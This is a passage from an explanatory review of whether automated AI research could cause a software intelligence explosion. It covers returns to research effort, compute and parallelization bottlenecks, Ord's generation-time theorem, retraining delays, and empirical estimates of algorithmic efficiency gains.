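These are years of overall AI progress, including the half that normally comes from more compute. With compute fixed, all of it has to come from software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement, or 24 doublings. Davidson and Houlden note that it took about three years to go from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major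 paradigm change.

### How much of this is feedback?

The model gives about a 60 per cent chance that *r* starts above 1, and about a 60 per cent chance of three years' progress in one year. These two outcomes need not occur in the same runs, because the initial speed-up does not depend on feedback.

If *r* stays at 0.8, with the other settings at their central values, each doubling takes about 5 per cent longer than the last. The first year after automation then brings 1.7 years' worth of software improvement if the initial speed-up is 2, 4.8 years' worth if it is 8, and 9.9 if it is 32. The corresponding figures for AI progress as a whole are 0.9, 2.4 and 4.9 years. Letting *r* fall further would lower these figures, especially the last, but a company in this position would still have an extraordinary year, even though its progress would be slowing throughout.

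Even when *r* starts above 1, the feedback may contribute little. At Davidson and Houlden's central values, the initial speed-up makes software progress 8 times as fast, and the acceleration that follows raises that pace by less than a third before *r* drops to 1. One reason is that parallel research is less productive in their model than in the example from Chan and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden's central values are equivalent to an initial λ − β of 0.05, compared with 0.39 in that example.

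So the 57 per cent mostly concerns the initial speed-up, and is only weak evidence for a self-sustaining explosion. Davidson and Houlden say that fitting ten years of progress into one would require the limit on software to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, and returns to stay favourable until software is close to it. They consider this plausible but unlikely.

### Guessed inputs

The probabilities are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, say that only the first digit of each result should be taken seriously, and name the distance to the limit as an especially large uncertainty. But they argue that the broad conclusion holds under changes to the model.

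Two changes to the assumptions barely affect the estimated chance of three years' progress in one year, but they raise the chance of ten years' progress. The first extends the room for improvement beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, which raises the chance of ten years' progress by about ten percentage points. The second lets the initial speed-up build over five years instead of arriving all at once, which addresses the objection that earlier AI systems would already have made the easy improvements. This version starts with a higher *r* and a more distant limit because it begins at an earlier date. The chance of three years' progress is then 59 per cent, and the chance of ten years' progress nearly doubles, to 32 per cent.

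The assumption that *r* falls in a straight line may matter more than any of the ranges. Davidson and Houlden say it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen while software is still far from its limit, for instance if further gains needed enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software was within a factor of ten of that limit. If *r* stayed at 1.2, an initial speed-up of 8 would lead to ten years of AI progress in less than eleven months. With the straight-line decline, the same starting values give well under half as much progress in a whole year. Existing data cannot show which is closer to the truth, because nobody has observed a field of AI approaching its limits.

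### Extrapolating over many orders of magnitude

Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, doubt that the Jones model is reliable for very large increases in research effort, since economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they note that the model sets no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress almost at once. But even an infinite number of researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the benefit of extra research effort depends on how good the software already is, so a sudden increase in researchers produces only a limited jump. This version is harder to estimate from data.

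The problem is most serious in Davidson and Houlden's fastest runs. They partly limit it by capping the initial speed-up at 32 and lowering *r* as software improves. They also concede that, by assuming smooth trends, they will underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, whether the present approach to AI stops producing gains soon after automation or superhuman AI discovers an entirely new one.

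### Would the gain end within a factor of ten?

Erdil and Barnett (2025), in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, accept that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. They think it is unlikely because research also needs experimental data, and experiments need compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between AI labour and compute, the value economists have estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, they expect the process to "fizzle out" before software becomes even ten times (one order of magnitude) more efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

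Replying in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson questions where the figure of less than one order of magnitude comes from and tries to reconstruct it. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weight on labour and compute, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is today. Davidson finds a maximum below ten implausible because of how AI researchers use compute, and expects a shortage of compute to slow progress only after several orders of magnitude of gains. Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, and leaves open whether he really disagrees with Erdil and Barnett about the overall conclusion.

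However, software could keep improving even if its pace of progress had a limit. Suppose that pace jumps to six times its present level and can go no higher. From then on, extra AI researchers add nothing, while each doubling makes the next one harder. If β is 0.25, the central value in Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the last, so progress does not accelerate after the initial jump. Software would still double ten times in about a year, as much as it would in two and a half years at the present rate. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right that any acceleration would end almost as soon as it began, and software could still improve much faster in the first year of automated research than in any year so far.

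Davidson and Houlden expect the explosion to last for at least several orders of magnitude, but their simulation can't settle the dispute. It sets the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute to 1, so adding researchers always speeds up progress at least a little, even when there are far too many for the available compute.

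## How the time needed for each cycle limits acceleration

In the Jones model, feedback is continuous. Each improvement adds to research effort as soon as someone finds it, and the extra effort immediately goes into finding the next one. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a better training method doesn't produce better AI researchers until a company has trained a model with it, which can take months.

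Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed near its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but steps that last months could make more difference.

### Ord's theorem

In Ord's model, a system with capability *A*ₙ builds a successor with capability

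*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

where *n* counts the trips around the feedback loop and *f*(*A*ₙ) is the gain from one trip. The gain can rise with capability as steeply as one likes. Ord treats the length of each trip as a separate quantity, the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor.

Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

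- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a limited time.
- The gains add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary, and exceeding one can't make up for failing the other. If only finitely many cycles have happened by some date, and each added a finite amount, then capability is still finite. If infinitely many cycles have happened but their gains add up to a finite total, capability stays bounded.

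Suppose capability starts at 1 and the first cycle takes six months. The table compares two processes. In the first, every cycle takes six months and each gain is the square of current capability. In the second, every gain is 1, but each cycle takes half as long as the last.

| Cycles completed | Fixed cycle, growing gains: time | Capability | Halving cycle, equal gains: time | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
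| 1 | 6 months | 2 | 6 months | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 | 9 months | 3 |
| 3 | 18 months | 42 | 10.5 months | 4 |
| 4 | 24 months | 1,806 | 11.25 months | 5 |
| 5 | 30 months | 3.3 million | 11.6 months | 6 |
| 20 | 10 years | Enormous but finite | 12 months, less 30 seconds | 21 |

With the fixed cycle, capability passes three million in two and a half years, but it never becomes infinite. In the matching continuous equation, capability grows at a rate of *A*² per six months and becomes infinite after six months. By then, the step-by-step process has gone from 1 to 2.

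With the halving cycle, capability becomes infinite after exactly a year, but 30 seconds earlier it is only 21. By then, a whole generation of AI takes 30 seconds to build in the model, so any real process would have diverged from it long before.

The cycles must shorten fast enough for their total time to stay finite. If each cycle took six months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on), the first hundred would take 31 months and the first million 86 months, but the total would still grow without limit. Yudkowsky's series of 2, 1 and ½ years satisfies both conditions because faster chips shorten the cycle itself.

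### Fast growth without a vertical asymptote

In the Jones model, all growth that is faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the model's equation. Some other continuous equations, such as d*A*/d*t* = *A* × ln *A*, produce faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote, although they are rare. In the step-by-step model, this kind of growth is the normal result when gains grow faster than capability and the length of the cycles can't shrink to zero.

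Falling doubling times and rising growth rates can both occur without an asymptote, so neither shows that one is coming. In the fixed-cycle example, the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3.8, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.55 over the first five cycles and keeps falling towards zero, because each six-month cycle contains more doublings than the last. Ord gives an example of rising growth rates, in which a capability measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year.

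For most practical purposes, a 310-fold gain in a year matters more than whether the curve has an asymptote. Ord similarly argues that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human rate, along with many of the same dangers.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Others take months, such as improving the main phase of training, or decades, such as replacing the machines that print chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

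Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth depends on the gain per cycle. If each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, capability then grows exponentially, at a faster rate than before. For example, if capability doubled with every cycle and the cycle shortened from a year to a month, growth would go from twofold a year to about 4,000-fold a year and then stop accelerating. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, since a falling generation time is a sign of acceleration that can be missed by measuring capability alone.

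### The length of a training run

Training is the most obvious step that could set a minimum time for each cycle. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model takes about three months.

The effect of a fixed three-month cycle can be worked out for the earlier example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Suppose that a company finishes a new model every three months, and that each model's research ability stays the same until its successor is ready. From the same starting pace, efficiency would improve by these factors:

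| Months from the start | Continuous feedback | New model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | Infinite since month 19 | 107 |
| 30 | | 1,900 |
| 36 | | 290,000 |

The fixed cycle time removes the asymptote and delays a 1,900-fold gain by a year. Progress still accelerates, with a further 150-fold gain in the next six months.

A company might also improve its AI systems between training runs. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson list better scaffolds, better prompts and short rounds of extra training as ways to do this. They report that a single technique often improves performance on particular tasks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and they expect companies to look much harder for such techniques if training becomes the bottleneck.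 This is compatible with Ord's doubts about the fastest loops, because these techniques could keep progress going for the few months until the next model is ready even if they could never replace training altogether.

Companies also have some choice over how long a training run lasts. They weigh the benefit of finishing sooner against the price of compute and how fast they expect that price to fall. Eth and Davidson argue that companies would have much more reason to choose shorter runs during an intelligence explosion, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

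### A faster run or a better model

More efficient training can produce a better model in the same time or an equally good model in less time, and a company can divide the gain between the two. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If it could repeat this with every generation, the runs would take 60, 20, 7 and 2 days and so on, for a total of 90 days. The generation times would then meet Ord's condition for as long as the gains continued.

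Forethought estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. Its central assumption is that software would have to double about five times for the pace of research to double if new models needed no training time. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling, all of which goes towards halving the length of the training run. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining always adds one doubling, so the proportional delay is greater when the feedback is strong. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

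On this reasoning, retraining slows the acceleration but can't prevent it, and the threshold for *r* stays at 1. If λ − β is 0.39, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency without retraining and about 3.6 with it.

The argument assumes that a training run needing half as much computation takes half as long. This may not hold for very short runs, because training consists of many small updates, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if companies can't spread training across enough chips at once.

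Forethought also built a simple simulation in which AI suddenly takes over all research while training runs are still long. Software initially doubles about every month, roughly ten times as fast as when the note appeared in early 2025. Half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training. These are the times until software efficiency becomes infinite in the simulation:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
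|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in the first calculation. The results differ because the simulation starts with a sudden jump in automation, when research is already fast but training runs are still long, whereas the first calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as research sped up. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already fallen to a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

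The simulation may understate the delay because it adds each day's computation to one continuous training run, so the company never has to start a new model from scratch. If real training runs have a minimum length, however short, Ord's theorem rules out all the dates in the table. Efficiency could still become very large, but only if researchers fitted more and more progress into each run.

### How much research can happen at once

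That last requirement is hard to meet. In the example with a new model every three months, efficiency at first takes longer than one cycle to double, but it doubles more than four times during the twelfth cycle.

The Jones model allows this because, as Ho and Whitfill objected, it sets no limit on parallel research. Suppose a doubling takes 4.5 months with the present research effort. If λ is 1.40, about 325 times as much effort would produce the same doubling in an hour. If λ is 0.50, a doubling in an hour would take 11 million times as much effort, but the model still allows it.

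Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them, and then repeat the process. Trammell therefore limits useful research effort to the smaller of two quantities, which changes the Jones equation to:

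d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × min(*E*, *P*)^λ

*E* is research effort, as before. *P* is what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research, doing the parts at the same time and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. The value of *P* here is the largest amount of effort that researchers can use productively at once.

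As long as *E* is below *P*, the limit has no effect. When *E* rises above *P*, the growth rate is *P*^λ ÷ *A*^β, and adding researchers does not raise it. If *P* is ten times the present effort and λ is 1.40, the doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take at least five and a half days, whether the workforce was 325 times its present size or 325 million times.

*P* isn't fixed, because better technology also makes it easier to divide up research. The long-run result depends on how fast *P* rises compared with efficiency. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, they work out as follows once the workforce has outgrown *P*:

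| Rise in *P* with each doubling of efficiency | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent or more | Accelerates as in the Jones model, with each doubling taking 76 per cent as long as the last |
| 80 per cent | Accelerates more slowly, with each doubling taking 88 per cent as long as the last |
| 65 per cent | Steady exponential growth |

If *P* rises by less than 65 per cent, progress slows down. An explosion therefore still requires an *r* above 1, but that is no longer enough. The missing number can't be estimated from the historical record if, as Trammell believes, past research was usually limited by a lack of researchers and money rather than a lack of ways to use them.

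Two things keep *P* finite in AI research. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner. (Whether there are enough chips is a separate problem.) Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

AI researchers should find the second problem easier than people do. New copies of a model can start work with everything the existing copies know, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in *P*. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers may eventually be able to make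 their AI researchers more varied than any human team.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and greater intelligence might reduce the number of experiments that have to happen in sequence. Trammell objects mainly to forecasts, especially of timing, that rely on *r* alone. To measure *P*, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

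## How fast AI algorithms have improved

Several of the earlier examples start with software progress doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months. Other estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to a year and a half. The choice affects both the speed of an explosion and the estimate of *r*, since historical estimates of *r* are proportional to the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency has grown half as fast as researchers believed, *r* is half as large.

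### Holding performance fixed

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) set out the basic method, which is to fix a level of performance and measure how much compute later methods need to match it. By 2019, matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 1/44 of the compute AlexNet had used, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

They counted compute in arithmetic operations, which separates software progress from hardware progress. A faster chip performs the same operations in less time, but only better methods or data can reduce the number of operations that training takes. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient over the same seven years, and that gain multiplies the one from software.

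Most studies report a halving time for compute. If the halving time is h months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/h). A halving time of 8.4 months means 1.43 halvings a year, and 2^1.43 is about 2.7. A training run that needs 100 units of compute this year would need about 37 next year for the same performance.

### The main estimates

Hernandez and Brown re-implemented later models. Most researchers since then have used published results, which gives them more data but means they must use statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every nine months, and contributed about as much to progress as the growth in compute.

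Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, judging each by how well it predicted the next word in standard texts. They started from a scaling law, an equation for how prediction error falls as a model and its training data grow. They then let each unit of model size and each word of data count for more each year, and estimated the yearly rates that best fit the results. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so multiplying the two rates gives the gain in compute efficiency. They found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

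Over the period from 2014 to 2023, these rates imply a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues were cautious about that number because their data contained no direct example of a gain even half as large. They also warned that some modern improvements might do little for small models.

Predicting the next word is a narrow skill, and tests of broader ability soon become too easy to be useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because many models were scored on several of the same tests, the paper could put all the models and tests on one scale and estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach a given point on it. Its main method gives a sixfold gain a year, close to the 4.5-month doubling time in the earlier examples. Two other methods give central estimates of 10-fold and 20-fold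 a year.

These figures are all for training, but the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on inference. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices to study inference, calculating what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given science or mathematics score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year.

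Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain part of that fall. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which face stiff competition because any company can host them. After taking out a 30 per cent yearly fall in hardware costs, they found a gain of 3.2-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 3.3-fold on mathematics. The result depends heavily on the choice of models. When they included every open-weight model, not just the best value at each date, they found no clear improvement on the science test.

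The cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because these models became larger and reasoned at greater length.

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who worked on both language-model studies, put software progress at about tenfold a year. His guess includes post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or a model that reasons at length.

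| Source | What it measures | Halving time | Yearly gain (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 9 months | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference prices, 2024–2025 | 7 months | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
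| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given level on 38 tests | 4.6 months | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement covering all training | 3.6 months | 10 (2 to 50) |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, except for the prices (90 per cent) and the Epoch AI guess (80 per cent).

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Estimates based on next-word prediction leave out gains from post-training, and Ho says that even the broader estimates don't fully capture them. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models alone brought a gain equivalent to using about ten times more training compute.

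The data are also sparse. Cunningham and colleagues describe estimates of training compute for models since 2024 as uncertain, and a few bad data points can produce absurd results. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year.

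The statistical methods have a weakness that more data wouldn't necessarily fix. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, has argued that this could make the estimate too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

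Developers may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, since some of what models learn carries over to other tasks.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli simulated whether a software intelligence explosion would occur, drawing random values for each uncertain quantity. The outcome depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 per cent of runs in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

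### Retraining old models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced modern components with older ones. Most replacements changed the compute required by less than a factor of two.

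Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard design before the Transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, but could still explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

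Varying the size of the training runs revealed most of the missing gain. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the Transformer's avoidable prediction error by about 19 per cent, but the LSTM's by only 14 per cent. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a 29th to reach a higher one. At the scale of 2017's large training runs, the same trend implies a 77-fold advantage.

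An improvement like this is scale-dependent, meaning its benefit grows with training compute. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training data is another example. The 2020 rule it replaced put too much of any extra compute into larger models, and at large scales that mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the compute of a typical large training run in 2023:

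| Change since 2012 | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version gave a total of 6,930-fold, of which scale-dependent changes accounted for about 2,700-fold. The revision halves both numbers but leaves the 2.6-fold remainder unchanged.

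Even that remainder may be too large. Most of it is an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman cites two studies in which this gain also grows with scale, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, from the largest LSTM runs at about 10¹⁷ operations to the 2023 figure of about 10²². If the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would be between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress across that range. But nobody has put nearly as much effort into tuning LSTMs at large scale as into tuning Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

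Scale dependence also means that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year and changes nothing else. Its models' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM of the same performance, but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, assuming the mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient.

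### What happens to *r* when compute is fixed

In a software intelligence explosion, training compute stays the same, so the advantage of a method already in use stops growing. Most existing estimates of *r* attribute all past efficiency gains to research, including those that appeared only because training runs became larger, so the estimates could be too high.

Tillman's note illustrates the size of the effect using the first version of the retraining results. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training compute growing as it actually did, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The halving time would then be about 13 months instead of about 7. With the same growth in research effort, *r* would be roughly half as large, so an estimate of 1.39 would fall to about 0.7, well below the threshold.

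That calculation fixes compute at a very low level, though. A company that automated its research today would have far more than 10¹⁸ operations to train with. If a company had had 2023's compute from the beginning, the same inventions would still have given it the full 3,360-fold gain. But it would have gained 352-fold as soon as it adopted the Transformer, and only about tenfold from everything else in the next six years, which is a doubling every 22 months.

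If compute were fixed at a high level, total progress might be no smaller, but it would depend much more on rare, large discoveries. We can't tell from the smooth historical trend how often AI researchers would make another discovery on the scale of the Transformer. An average *r* estimated from that trend could be too high for most of an intelligence explosion and far too low when researchers made such a discovery.

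Tillman also describes how scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may allow improvements that were useless or invisible at smaller scales. If so, an explosion that began with much larger computers than today's might have more ideas to draw on than the historical record suggests. But this argument relies on discoveries nobody has made, whereas the slowdown at fixed compute has some experimental support.

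The faster recent estimates would instead raise *r*. Ho notes that several calculations of *r* assume efficiency grows threefold a year. Assuming tenfold growth would roughly double *r*, because efficiency would then double 2.1 times as often. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though still possible.

### How much of the progress is better data?

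The gains in these studies partly reflect better training data, because a model that learns from better text needs less compute to reach the same score. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data has been the main source of progress, although changes to model designs and training methods have recently begun to matter more. As Ho summarises the case, developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic data written by other AI models. They also spend billions of dollars on data.

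DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT. Learning from a stronger model reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available.

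In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute requirement 12-fold, compared with only 3.7-fold for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design.

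Together, the two changes gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the separate gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold. The yearly rate is also lower than most estimates from published results. Patel and Han note that their experiments were too small to show many scale-dependent gains and left out synthetic data and text written by experts.

The balance could differ for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful selection helps it a lot, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small models can't measure.

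Neither better data nor scale-dependent methods fully explain the progress. Ho observes that AI systems improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods. But some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and copied models still found very fast progress.

For the feedback loop, it matters whether AI systems can produce the better data themselves. They could automate choosing and filtering text, since they can train small models on different selections and compare the results. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this point to Patel and Han, who agree that automation might speed up this kind of progress considerably. But filtering the same web pages can't keep yielding gains for ever, and if past progress depended on buying more work from human experts, a software loop with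 human labour held fixed would lose part of what drove it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the shortage of data about real jobs, among other obstacles, and concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

### The argument from MMLU scores

Some critics see diminishing returns in AI test scores. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Yearly gains fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that these trends refute the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion.

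But no model can score more than 100 per cent on MMLU, so the gains have to shrink as models approach the top, however fast their ability grows. The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues relates ability to score with an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The table applies such a curve to two imaginary series of models that both start at 50 per cent. Ability rises by the same amount every year in the first series, while in the second each year's rise is 20 per cent larger than the last.

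| Year | Steady progress: score | Points gained | Accelerating progress: score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 73.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 90.0 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 97.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 99.5 | 2.1 |

The yearly gains shrink in both cases, and in the fourth year the accelerating models gain fewer points than the steady ones. Slowing progress would also produce shrinking gains, so we can't tell from the MMLU record whether progress has been accelerating, steady or slowing.

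Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved at a steady rate on a combined scale that includes harder tests. This doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because compute and research effort were also growing quickly. El Louadi may well be right that each improvement costs more than the last, but that alone wouldn't show whether *r* is above 1, and total spending on AI is too broad a measure of research effort to settle it.

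MMLU scores are more useful for comparing models that had the same training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scored much higher than GPT-3 had in 2020 with about the same training compute. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho derives an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year from that comparison.

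## Estimates of how progress responds to research effort

Estimating *r* requires the growth rate of research effort as well as that of efficiency. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply high returns if the number of researchers had barely changed, but low returns if it had grown tenfold. Central estimates of *r* for software range from about 0.8 to 4, and much of the spread comes from different ways of counting effort.

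### Dividing one growth rate by the other

The quickest method, as in the Moore's law example, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations.

The method assumes that progress is steady. In the Jones model, the growth rate of efficiency itself rises or falls at a proportional rate of:

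λ × growth rate of effort − β × growth rate of efficiency

When progress is steady, this difference is zero and the ratio of the two growth rates equals *r*. When progress is speeding up, the difference is positive and the ratio is below the true *r*, and when progress is slowing down, the ratio is above it.

Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth can greatly understate *r* when research effort speeds up. Suppose that λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is 1.39, and that research effort has long grown by about 54 per cent a year. It then starts to grow 2.4-fold a year, close to the growth in staff at leading AI companies that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports for the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Efficiency growth responds gradually, because it depends on the level of effort, which takes time to build up. The ratio is therefore 0.89 over the first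 year and 1.13 over the first three years, though *r* is still 1.39. If λ is 0.50 and β is 0.36, which also makes *r* 1.39, the ratio is 0.90 over the first three years.

Erdil and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion, that the ratio works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small.

### Fitting the Jones model

The other method is to find the values of λ and β that best fit a record of effort and efficiency over time. The Jones equation implies that the increase in *A*^β over any period is proportional to the integral of *E*^λ over that period. This holds however effort varies, so the method doesn't need steady progress.

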